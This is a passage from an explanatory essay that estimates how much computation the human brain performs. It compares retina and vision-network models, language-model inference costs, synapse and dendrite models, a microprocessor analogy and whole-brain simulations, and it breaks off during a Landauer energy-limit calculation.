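In 2019 Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a network of this kind on recordings from the retinas of salamanders watching natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses. When the same scene is repeated, the retina's own responses have a correlation of about 0.8 with each other, so the network had little room to improve by this measure.

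Tanaka and colleagues give the sizes of its layers, which is enough to work out its cost. The input is a film of 50 × 50 points covering the last 40 time steps of 10 milliseconds. The first layer looks for eight patterns, each 15 × 15 points and 40 steps long, at every position in the film. The second looks for eight larger patterns in the results, and the last combines everything into a firing rate for each ganglion cell. If we count each multiplication and each addition as one FLOP, and run the network a hundred times a second for 2,500 cells, the cost is as follows:

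| Layer | Units | Multiplications per unit | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,368 | 9,000 | 18.7 billion |
| Second | 5,408 | 968 | 1.0 billion |
| Output | 2,500 | 5,408 | 2.7 billion |

The total is 22.4 billion, which matches the figure Carlsmith got from Stephen Baccus, one of the network's designers. That is about 9 million FLOP/s per ganglion cell. At that rate, a million cells would take 9 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about 9,000 times Moravec's figure for the same retina. Multiplying this by his volume ratio raises the brain mark from 10¹⁴ to nearly 10¹⁸.

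The result depends heavily on how many cells share the first two layers. The experiments typically recorded 5 to 15 cells at once. If 15 cells share the layers, each accounts for 1.3 billion FLOP/s, and the retina alone would need more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith used 2,500, the number of points in the input, but wrote that he had no clear idea how to choose the right number. He roughly estimated that a different network, which Eleanor Batty and colleagues trained on primate retinas in 2017, would need about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a million cells.

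Some of this computation comes from the network's design, which wasn't meant to minimize it. The first layer recalculates each pattern over all 40 time steps whenever a new frame arrives. If every pattern could be split into a shape and a time course, the program could apply the shape once to the new frame, store the result, and then weight the last 40 stored results. Each unit would need 225 + 40 = 265 multiplications instead of 9,000, and the whole network would run at about 4.3 billion FLOP/s, a fifth of the original. Real retinal patterns may not all split this way, but the example shows how much a simple change might reduce the computation.

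The classic linear-nonlinear model is smaller. It applies one pattern for each ganglion cell, then uses a curve to turn the result into a firing rate. With a pattern of 15 × 15 points that splits in the same way, it needs about 53,000 FLOP/s per cell, or 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for a million cells. This is 50 times Moravec's figure and less than a hundredth of the 2019 network's.

The evidence on whether such a model is good enough is mixed. *A Virtual Retina for Studying Population Coding* reports that a linear-nonlinear model worked well enough to be the basis of a retinal prosthetic. But *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (2017) found that deep networks were markedly more accurate than linear-nonlinear models on natural scenes. In *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits*, Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018) stacked two linear-nonlinear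 stages. Their models had only thousands of parameters and predicted spikes 53% better than classic linear-nonlinear models, but were tested on random flicker, which is easier to predict than natural scenes.

It is also unclear what these models have to get right. Baccus told Carlsmith that a correlation doesn't reflect what a signal means, so a model could score well and still miss a tiger hiding in the bushes. Conversely, a model could spend most of its arithmetic on details of the spike trains that the rest of the brain ignores. *Fixational eye movements enhance the precision of visual information* notes that current models capture the responses of ganglion cells very precisely but don't directly show how well those responses convey the scene.

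The nearly 10,000-fold gap has at least two sources. Moravec estimated the computation needed for a short list of useful detections, while the networks reproduce the firing of individual cells. The networks also use more computation than that task needs. Carlsmith suspected that this waste explained a large part of the gap, because an image classifier uses about half as much computation as the 2019 network, even though it takes in about 20 times as many pixels, in colour, and names the object in the picture. He treated the retina networks as weak evidence for placing the brain higher on the chart, which seems about right.

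### Whether the rest of the brain is like the retina

Even if somebody settled how much computation the retina does, it would still be an unrepresentative sample of the brain. Signals pass through the retina almost entirely in one direction, while the cortex has many feedback loops. The retina probably changes less with experience than the cortex does. It also has to be thin, fit inside the eye and let light through to the cells at the back.

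The retina may work as it does partly because its output has to pass through the million fibres of the optic nerve, a limit that doesn't apply to most of the brain. Lindsey, Ganguli and Deny (2018), in *Identifying the constraints and redundancies shaping the retinal code*, trained artificial networks to classify objects. When they allowed only a few units in the early layers, to imitate a narrow nerve, those units came to respond to a spot and its surroundings, as ganglion cells do. When they allowed many more units, the early layers responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex typically do.

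None of this shows whether a gram of cortex needs more computing than a gram of retina. The loops and the learning suggest that it does. Moravec argued instead that evolution has probably packed more computing into the retina than into average brain tissue, because vision is so important to survival. Several retina specialists whom Carlsmith interviewed were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina, and one of them, Markus Meister, didn't see it as especially simple compared with other circuits.

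### An image classifier and the visual cortex

Starting from the cortex avoids the retina's peculiarities. Networks that classify photographs perform a task that people perform with the visual cortex, and their internal workings resemble it to some degree. A network trained only to name objects accounted for about half of the predictable variation in the firing of cells in monkeys' V1, the first visual area of the cortex. A network trained directly on recordings from those cells did no better.

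Carlsmith based an estimate on EfficientNet-B2, a classifier that sorts images into 1,000 categories at roughly human accuracy, using about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching them takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The visual cortex has perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. If the visual cortex only classified images, and the network did this as well as people do, scaling up by neuron count would give just 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain.

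Carlsmith didn't think either condition held. Activity in a mouse's V1 also reflects how the mouse is moving and where it thinks it is in a maze. In the monkey recordings, the image explained at least 15% of the variation in only about half of the cells, so the classifier accounts for something like 7% of what V1 cells do overall. People also distinguish many more than 1,000 kinds of object, and they cope better with odd angles and settings. In one test using photographs taken in unusual conditions, the networks of the time were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate.

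He therefore corrected for the share of the visual cortex's capacity that this task uses and for the extra computing a network would need to be fully as good as a person.

| | Share of visual cortex used | Extra computing | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10 times | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 1% | 100 times | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 0.3% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

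The estimate depends mostly on the corrections, which together raise it by a factor of 100 to more than 300,000. Carlsmith admitted that he had pulled the 1,000 "out of thin air". His deeper worry was that the share might not be a real quantity, and he compared it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. If there is no true fraction, even a cautious answer like "at least a millionth" can't be correct.

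He still took the result as weak evidence that the brain mark isn't far above 10¹⁷. A whole-brain figure well above that would require assuming that the classifier does only about a thousandth of what would be needed to replace a hundredth of V1, which seemed low to him.

### Drexler's argument for less than a petaflop

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, used the same kind of comparison in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) to argue for a fairly low estimate. In a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, he writes that several comparisons between narrow AI tasks and the matching brain tasks suggest that a petaflop computer (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) exceeds the brain's "basic functional capacity".

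Deep Speech 2, a program from the Chinese company Baidu, transcribed speech about as accurately as people using roughly 10⁹ FLOP/s. A petaflop computer could run a million copies at once, so the brain would match that computer only if understanding speech took no more than a millionth of the brain, or about 86,000 neurons. Drexler put the share at more than 0.1%, which gives at most 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. Google's translation system used 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate a sentence a second. Assuming that this task takes 1% of the brain, the whole brain comes to 10¹³ FLOP/s. Kurzweil had earlier made the same kind of estimate from a program that located sounds about as well as people do, using 10¹¹ calculations per second. He assumed that it did the work of 0.1% of the brain and got 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain.

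Drexler's argument is stronger than a single estimate in one respect, because he doesn't need to know precisely what share of the brain each task uses. His examples fall below a petaflop by a factor of 100 or more, so his conclusion would still hold if speech took 0.01% of the brain instead of 0.1%.

This approach is weaker in its choice of examples. He could only use tasks that programs already did well in 2019, and engineers tend to automate a task early if it needs little computing. A sample of such tasks will make it look as if replacing the brain takes little computing. Deep Speech 2 also turned sound into text without understanding it, while a person who hears a sentence usually does both at once. If most of the brain activity during listening goes into understanding, the program replaces a much smaller share of that activity than it seems to.

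### What present AI models cost to run

Language models can now do much of what was missing from Drexler's examples, so the computation they use is better evidence. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it does about two FLOP for every parameter it uses, where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The companies behind the strongest commercial models generally don't publish their sizes, but the Chinese company DeepSeek did for R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, so it needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, plus some more when the text is long.

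People speak at around three tokens a second. At that rate, R1 uses about 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, roughly 1/450 of Moravec's figure and 1/4,500 of Drexler's petaflop. A much larger model, using a trillion parameters per token, would need 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, still below both.

Reasoning models write a lot of text before they answer, so the total computation for a task is a fairer measure than the computation per second. A brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would use 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. With that much computation, R1 could process nearly 50 million tokens, more than a person could read in a year of full-time work. Models of this size now need fewer tokens than that to complete many programming tasks that take a person an hour, so 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more than enough for those tasks. At Moravec's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the limit is 5 million tokens, which is ample for most of them, though a program that keeps rereading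 a large body of code can exceed that.

Images take more computation. Many models convert a picture into something like a thousand tokens. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, uses 17 billion parameters per token, so it needs about 3.4 × 10¹³ FLOP for a picture and 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for ten pictures a second. That is 34,000 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. Basing an estimate for the visual cortex on Maverick would raise it by the same factor. Maverick can answer questions about the picture, while EfficientNet-B2 only picks a label, but nobody knows how much of the extra computation is necessary.

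These models don't match people evenly. One model can translate between dozens of languages and pass examinations in law and chemistry, then misread a simple diagram or lose track of a long project. Carlsmith's standard was enough computing for any cognitive task a brain can do, so the figure depends on the most demanding tasks, and cheap success at the others can't show that it is low. Learning is an obvious gap. R1's parameters stay fixed while it works, whereas a person who spends an hour on a problem comes away changed by it. Updating the parameters after every token by the usual training method would only about triple the arithmetic, but a model that did this still might not learn a new job as well as a person does. (Training the model in the first place costs far more, which matters for the crossing dates.)

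Anyone who thinks the brain mark is well above 10¹⁵ now has to explain what the extra computing is for. Language, programming and a good deal of reasoning need less than that, at least at the level models have reached. The extra might go to, for example, skilled movement, learning from a few examples, or staying reliable over weeks of work. These abilities may take that much computing, or they may only need better software, and we can't use the functional method to find out which until a program has them.

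## Estimating from neurons and synapses

The mechanistic method adds up the arithmetic needed to imitate the brain's parts. It doesn't need a program that already does what the brain does, so it can cover every region, including those whose function nobody can yet describe. But the modeller has to decide which features of the parts matter, and that choice can change the estimate by many powers of ten.

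### Synapses, firing rates and operations

Most estimates of this kind use one formula:

operations per second = synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

When a neuron fires, the spike travels to all its outgoing synapses. The average number of signals reaching a synapse is therefore roughly the average firing rate of the neurons. Carlsmith used these inputs:

| Input | Low | High |
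|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Signals per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per signal | 1 | 100 |
| **FLOP/s for the brain** | **10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |

The range for synapses comes from anatomy. Neurons have between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses each on average, and nobody has a precise count for a whole human brain. Synapses are hard to count because they are too small to see without an electron microscope (less than a thousandth of a millimetre across) and begin to decay soon after death.

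The firing rate is harder to estimate. Some neurons can exceed 100 spikes a second, but most recordings from living animals show rates between 0.01 and 10. Even these rates may be too high, because electrodes detect active cells more easily than silent ones. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex rarely fire.

Energy use gives a separate check on the average firing rate. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated how much energy each spike uses and concluded that the brain's energy supply can sustain an average of only 0.16 spikes a second per neuron in the human cortex. With assumptions that minimized the energy per spike, he got 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith gave this evidence the most weight. If the true average were 10 spikes a second, the top of his range would rise to 10¹⁸.

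The figure of one FLOP per signal comes from a simple picture of a synapse. A spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, and a computer can imitate this with one addition. The addition doesn't need to be precise. One study found that synapses have at least 26 distinguishable strengths, while another suggests that some have only two. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be enough.

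A real synapse is more complicated. Its channels open and close over about 20 milliseconds, so the effect of a spike builds up and fades. Rahul Sarpeshkar, the engineer whose retina measurements appeared earlier, allows 40 FLOP for this. Synapses also fail at random, but a computer can imitate that with little computation unless the brain controls the failures in some complicated way. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some room for anything else.

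The formula counts no computation for a synapse when no spike is arriving, but many simulations update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, at least a thousand times the number of signals. Carlsmith regards the extra work as an engineering problem, because a better-designed computer could skip the idle synapses.

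The formula leaves out the computation needed to determine when each neuron fires. This can take about as much computation as the synapses do, even though there are thousands of synapses for every neuron, because a simulation may recalculate a neuron's state a thousand times a second, while a synapse receives a signal once a second or less.

| Model of when a neuron fires | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
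|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold, checked every 10 ms | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's two equations, 1 ms steps | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations, 0.1 ms steps | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |

In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that explain how charged atoms flowing through a neuron's membrane produce a spike. Eugene Izhikevich's much shorter model reproduces the main firing patterns without tracking the separate flows. Carlsmith thinks using the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for every neuron would probably be more than enough to match what the brain does. He also argues that learning and slower chemical signals wouldn't add much to the total computation, although neuroscientists understand them less well.

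Many other published estimates multiply the same quantities and get between 10¹² and 10¹⁷. They would all be wrong if counting signals at synapses were the wrong approach, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Kurzweil's firing rate and the 2025 estimate

Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ is high because he assumed a high firing rate. He used 10¹⁴ synapses, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, and one calculation per signal. But he assumed that each synapse receives 200 signals a second, because his 2005 book gives neurons a reset time of five milliseconds. With an average of one spike a second, his other inputs would give 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec's figure. To get 10¹⁹, Kurzweil kept the rate of 200 and allowed a thousand calculations per signal to account for how signals interact in a neuron's branches.

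On Lennie's figures, an average of 200 spikes a second would take more than a hundred times the energy the brain uses. The 200 makes more sense as the number of time steps in a second. A spike could arrive in any five-millisecond interval, so a computer that can't skip idle synapses would have to check each one 200 times a second. 10¹⁶ would then be an estimate for an inefficient simulation, and a more efficient simulation could need far less computation.

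*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* uses an even higher firing rate, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, for one of its two estimates. It assumes 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and counts about one operation per synapse each time a neuron fires, which gives 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. With Carlsmith's firing rates, the same calculation gives roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

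The paper's headline figure of 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s comes from an estimate of the brain's memory, about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ bytes, or 6 × 10¹⁹ bits. The calculation assumes that one operation takes up three 64-bit numbers (two inputs and a result) and that the brain works through its entire memory every 50 milliseconds:

6 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (3 × 64 × 0.05) ≈ 6.2 × 10¹⁸

Nobody has measured a memory of this size. The estimate counts two patterns of spikes as different memories even if their timing differs by only 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. This is the Planck time, which the paper takes as the shortest physically possible interval. A spike lasts about a millisecond, and there is no evidence that neurons can distinguish patterns anywhere near this finely.

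The estimate also assumes that the brain's neurons form groups of five, nested inside larger groups. The paper's conservative memory figure leaves out the nesting and comes to 8.24 × 10¹⁵ bytes. Using that figure in the same formula gives about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 900 times less than the headline figure.

Even with a correct figure for memory, we wouldn't know how fast the brain computes. The formula assumes that the brain goes through its entire memory 20 times a second, and the paper gives no evidence that it does. The paper also acknowledges that its proposed architecture isn't well suited to floating-point operations. Its figure of 6.24 × 10¹⁸ is therefore a poor reason to raise the brain's mark on the chart.

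### What a model can leave out

A spike involves channels opening, proteins changing shape and an enormous number of atoms moving. Replacing all this with one addition assumes that these details affect behaviour only through the timing of spikes and the strength of synapses.

Carlsmith argues for leaving out detail on the grounds that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the cell sends. A model neuron that responds to the same inputs with the same outputs could therefore replace the real one, even if its insides were completely different. This is a good reason to concentrate on inputs and outputs, but it doesn't show that the relation between them is simple. A modeller might still need a lot of internal detail to get the outputs right.

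Studies of some small circuits suggest that much of the detail is unnecessary. About 30 neurons in the stomach of a crab or lobster produce a rhythm that drives its muscles. In 2004 Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit, varying the synapse strengths and the properties of the cells. Very different versions produced almost the same rhythm, so a model doesn't need the exact values from a particular animal.

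But Eve Marder, who worked on that study, told Carlsmith that the circuit's biological details also help it switch smoothly between modes of activity, which most models can't reproduce. A modeller who tested only the steady rhythm would wrongly conclude that those details don't matter. This mistake is easier to make in the cortex, where researchers often don't know what a circuit is for.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates show how the cost of running a model of a human brain in real time depends on the level of detail. These are five of their levels:

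| Level | What the model follows | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking network | Individual neurons, spikes and synapses | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and channels along each neuron's branches | 10²² |
| Metabolism | Chemical concentrations as well | 10²⁵ |
| Single molecules | The random behaviour of each molecule | 10⁴³ |

The computation required rises because a more detailed model has more parts to simulate and usually needs shorter time steps. These figures are rough. Carlsmith points out that the method Sandberg and Bostrom used for other levels would give 10¹⁹ FLOP per second for the spiking network, from 10¹⁵ synapses, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates a second. His own range is lower than their estimate for the spiking network, mostly because he counts signals instead of time steps.

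In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between a spiking network and metabolism. The computing power required varies by seven powers of ten across that range. Most participants were already interested in emulation, so the poll is weak evidence of what neuroscientists in general believe.

### How much computing happens in the dendrites

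Dendrites, the branches that collect a neuron's incoming signals, are the most serious challenge to the lower estimates. Signals that arrive close together on one branch can strengthen each other, and a branch can produce a spike of its own. One study of living rats found five to ten times as many spikes in the dendrites as in the cell bodies. The simplest models leave out both effects and treat dendrites as wires that carry each signal to the cell body.

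In a 2015 blog post, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers argued that Kurzweil's method was out of date because it ignored all this. He compared a single neuron to a small convolutional network, a type of AI network that applies the same pattern of weights at many positions in an image. He estimated about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain, which he called a lower bound because it leaves out the work of proteins and genes. He used this estimate to argue that a singularity this century was unlikely.

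Dettmers's figure works out to about 12 billion FLOP/s per neuron. He wrote that most neurons fire 50 to 1,000 times a second, far more than Lennie's energy figures allow, but even at 1,000 times a second, each firing would need 12 million FLOP. Most of the difference between his estimate and Carlsmith's therefore comes from how much computation he assigns to each neuron. His starting counts also conflict. He gives the brain 10 trillion synapses, but 86 billion neurons with 5,000 synapses each, the bottom of his range for the cerebrum, would have more than 400 trillion.

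David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested a similar idea more directly. They took a detailed computer model of one large neuron in a rat's cortex, sent random patterns of spikes into its 1,278 synapses, and recorded its voltage and spikes. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict this output one millisecond at a time.

In the 2020 version of the study, the network needed seven layers, each with 128 channels. Given a millisecond with a spike and one without, it scored the one with the spike higher about 99% of the time. It also accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage at the cell body. The version published in *Neuron* in 2021 gives the necessary depth as five to eight layers.

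To find out what made the neuron so hard to imitate, they removed the effect of its NMDA receptors. These channels respond to a signal differently depending on the voltage already present in that part of the dendrite, so one signal can change the effect of another. Without them, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to imitate the neuron.

Carlsmith calculated the cost of the seven-layer network. Each layer looks back over 35 milliseconds, so the multiplications for every millisecond of the neuron's activity are:

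- First layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 = 5.7 million
- Other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million

Each multiplication comes with an addition, so each neuron takes about 18 million FLOP per millisecond, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. With 10¹¹ neurons, the brain would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, twice Dettmers's figure and 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

This shows that a simple sum of inputs can't reproduce everything the detailed model does, but it doesn't show that a neuron needs 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The researchers described their network as an upper bound, since a smaller one might do as well. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same detailed neuron using a model with fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters, which gives each neuron slowly fading memories and combines the inputs in two stages. If the model uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition every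 millisecond, it needs about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, a thousandth of the earlier estimate for the same neuron. That would be 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the brain.

The seven-layer network may also reproduce more detail than the brain uses. It predicts exact voltages and the timing of each spike to the millisecond, while many circuits may depend only on how often a neuron fires. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues used a small two-layer network to predict the firing rate of another detailed model neuron. It accounted for 94% of the variation, compared with 82% for a single-layer network.

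Dario Amodei, who advised on Carlsmith's study, suggested a more general reason to expect that modeling dendrites takes little extra compute. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding them and applying one nonlinear step, such as a threshold, takes about 1,010 FLOP if the nonlinear step takes 10. If the neuron has ten branches, each with its own nonlinear step, the total rises only to 1,120. Dendrites form a tree, in which each branch passes its result to a larger one, so there can't be more nonlinear steps than inputs. The total therefore rises at most about elevenfold.

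However, this comparison assumes that the simple model adds all 1,000 inputs at every time step. If each input receives one spike a second, only one spike arrives per millisecond on average, and Carlsmith's formula counts one FLOP for it. Recalculating all hundred branches would take 1,100 FLOP per millisecond. The tree argument therefore gives a low total only if the computer can skip inactive branches.

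Experiments on real neurons can't easily settle this. Researchers can't record or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once, so they don't know which patterns of input it normally receives or how it would respond to arbitrary ones. Both the seven-layer network and its smaller successor imitate a model of a neuron, and that model may be wrong.

Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed training a real neuron to do a task that such a network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do a great deal of useful computing. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Carlsmith, was very sceptical that it would work. A neuron that takes a large network to predict can't necessarily do what the network does, just as a storm can't do what the supercomputer forecasting it does.

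### Testing the method on a microprocessor

The mechanistic method would be more convincing if it gave the right answer for a machine of known speed. The 6502 microprocessor, which Carlsmith used to illustrate the problem of finding a brain's algorithm, is a good test case. Its simulated version has 3,510 transistors, and engineers know exactly what the chip does.

An instruction on the 6502 takes two to seven clock ticks. If we take four as typical, a chip running at a million ticks a second executes 250,000 instructions a second, or 0.25 MIPS.

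Now suppose that someone who knows nothing about instructions simulates the chip from its parts. The simulation treats each transistor as a switch and checks it twice per tick, because the chip does different things in the two halves of the clock cycle. If each check takes one operation, the cost of one instruction is

3,510 transistors × 2 checks × 4 ticks = 28,080 operations

The simulation therefore needs about 7 billion operations a second to imitate a chip that executes 250,000 instructions a second. A more detailed simulation could calculate the voltages at every transistor. With 1,000 steps per tick and 100 operations per transistor at each step, it would need 1.4 billion operations per instruction. An emulator carries out the 6502's instructions directly, without simulating the transistors, and might need a few dozen operations for each one.

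| What the program imitates | Operations per 6502 instruction |
|---|---|
| Instructions | a few dozen |
| Transistors as switches | about 28,000 |
| Voltages at each transistor | about 1.4 billion |

All three programs could play the same game, so each gives an amount of computing that is enough to play it. But using the transistor figure as the chip's own speed would overstate that speed by a factor of more than 10,000. An estimate of the brain's speed based on simulating neurons could be too high for the same reason. Skipping the transistors that aren't changing would lower the chip estimate, just as skipping idle synapses lowers the estimate for a brain, but the chip estimate would still be based on switches rather than instructions.

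Leaving out detail can also make a simulation fail. The 6502 stores some of its information as electric charge on wires that are briefly disconnected from everything else. A simulation that included every transistor but omitted this charge would need almost as much computation as one that included it, and could not run the game. A modeller working only from a wiring diagram might not think to include the charge.

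One way to look for the right level is to study the chip as neuroscientists study brains, which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording did in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the 6502 running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and applied standard neuroscience methods to the results. In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn, much as researchers study what an animal can't do after damage to part of its brain.

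Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Disabling some transistors stopped only one game. These belong to general circuits that only that game happened to depend on at that stage, though a researcher might wrongly conclude that some were specialised for *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording also looked at how individual transistors responded to the brightness of the screen and at patterns of activity across the chip. They found plenty of structure, but it didn't show them how the chip processes information.

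The researchers who studied the 6502 chip had complete recordings and a perfect wiring diagram, which no one has for a human brain. More data alone might therefore not tell neuroscientists which details to leave out. The comparison is limited because engineers designed the 6502 so that programmers could ignore its transistors, whereas the brain did not evolve to meet any such requirement. There may be no neural equivalent of the instruction set, in which case a program that works like the brain would have to model the neurons more closely.

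### What brain simulations have reproduced

If a simplified brain model behaved like the whole animal, the computing power used to run it would be enough to replace that animal's brain. No simulation has done this. The closest attempts simulate small animals, and their results suggest that the main obstacle is missing knowledge rather than slow computers.

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Even a simulation that used Hodgkin–Huxley equations for every neuron would need only about 360 million FLOP/s. According to Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 could buy a computer faster than that before 2000. Yet Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm simulation project, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the worm's behaviour. Since then, researchers have built models with simulated bodies that reproduce particular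 behaviours, but not the worm's full range.

A faster computer can't supply the information missing from the connection map. The map doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another or, in some cases, whether it excites or inhibits that neuron. It also leaves out chemicals that spread between cells and change how whole circuits respond.

Models of the fruit fly brain show how much the connections between neurons can explain. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the adult fly's central brain with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, which slowly leak away, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The researchers took the connections from a map of a real fly's brain and used each neuron's predicted chemical signals to decide whether it excites or inhibits others.

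Switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. The model also predicted which neurons in between were important, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of these predictions. For this behaviour, the wiring evidently matters much more than the detailed properties of each cell.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled 64 cell types in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They kept the connections as mapped and used machine learning to adjust the unknown properties of the neurons until the network could detect movement in videos. Its activity then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, although they hadn't trained it on recordings of neurons. Knowing the circuit's function helped them estimate the properties that the map left out. Nobody can describe the function of most of the human brain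 that precisely.

Simple neurons like Shiu's take 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s each, so the fly model needs roughly a billion FLOP/s. That is about a thousand times Moravec's estimate for an insect, and Kurzweil's is a few times higher still. But the model doesn't learn and can't steer a body through the air, so this figure doesn't cover everything a fly does. A full replacement will need more computation if those abilities depend on details the model leaves out, but it could need less if much of the brain's wiring is unnecessary.

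Simulations of mammals are much larger but have reproduced less behaviour. In 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions simulated a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. The model divides each neuron into many compartments and calculates the voltage in each. Fugaku took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

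Fugaku's peak speed is about 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so it could have done at most 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in that time. Scaling up from 9 million neurons to 86 billion gives a ceiling of about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP/s for a human brain at this level of detail. The actual requirement would be lower, since simulations rarely come near a computer's peak speed. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10²² FLOP/s for electrophysiology is therefore a plausible figure for the computing power needed to run such a model.

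The run doesn't show that this much detail is either necessary or enough for a mouse's behaviour. The simulated cortex had no body, didn't learn, and was given none of a mouse's tasks. Dettmers objected to earlier brain simulations for the same reason, saying that researchers could check whether the activity looked like a brain's but couldn't say what it meant. He thought a simulated visual system would be useful evidence about AI only if it could do something like recognise objects in photographs.

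Brains are noisy, so it would be unreasonable to test a brain model by whether it matches a brain's activity spike for spike. In one large simulation by Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, changing a single spike among millions reorganised the firing of the whole network within half a second. A better test is whether a model responds sensibly to new situations and to damage, as an animal would.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the brain by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. By these definitions, the Fugaku model isn't yet a simulation of a mouse's behaviour, although it is a simulation of a cortex in the ordinary sense. A replacement cost covers only a simulation, so an emulation may cost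 far more.

They report that researchers have already run simplified models close to the size of a human brain on large groups of GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic for AI. For models of mammal brains, the main hardware limits are now memory and the links between chips, as one would expect from the memory wall. Memory also limited an earlier simulation by Izhikevich, which would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic strengths. He didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed the connections at every time step, which required more arithmetic.

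Zanichelli and colleagues say it is still unresolved which biological details an emulation needs. They recommend starting with small animals and recording the wiring, activity and molecular make-up of the same individual worm, fish or fly. Larson made a related suggestion to Carlsmith, that once researchers have a model that behaves like the animal, they can remove one detail at a time and see when the behaviour breaks down.

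## Estimating from energy, communication and behaviour

Anyone who counts signals at synapses has to decide which parts of a neuron matter. Researchers can study the brain's energy use, internal communication and behaviour without making that decision first. But converting any of these into operations per second requires a further assumption, and the resulting estimate usually depends mostly on that assumption.

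### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer, who worked at IBM, argued that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and a machine resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one, which lowers the cell's entropy (a measure of how many states a system could be in) by k ln 2. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and at temperature T this means giving off heat of at least

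E = kT ln 2

The brain is at about 310 kelvin, so E is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by E gives the largest number of bits it could erase per second:

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹

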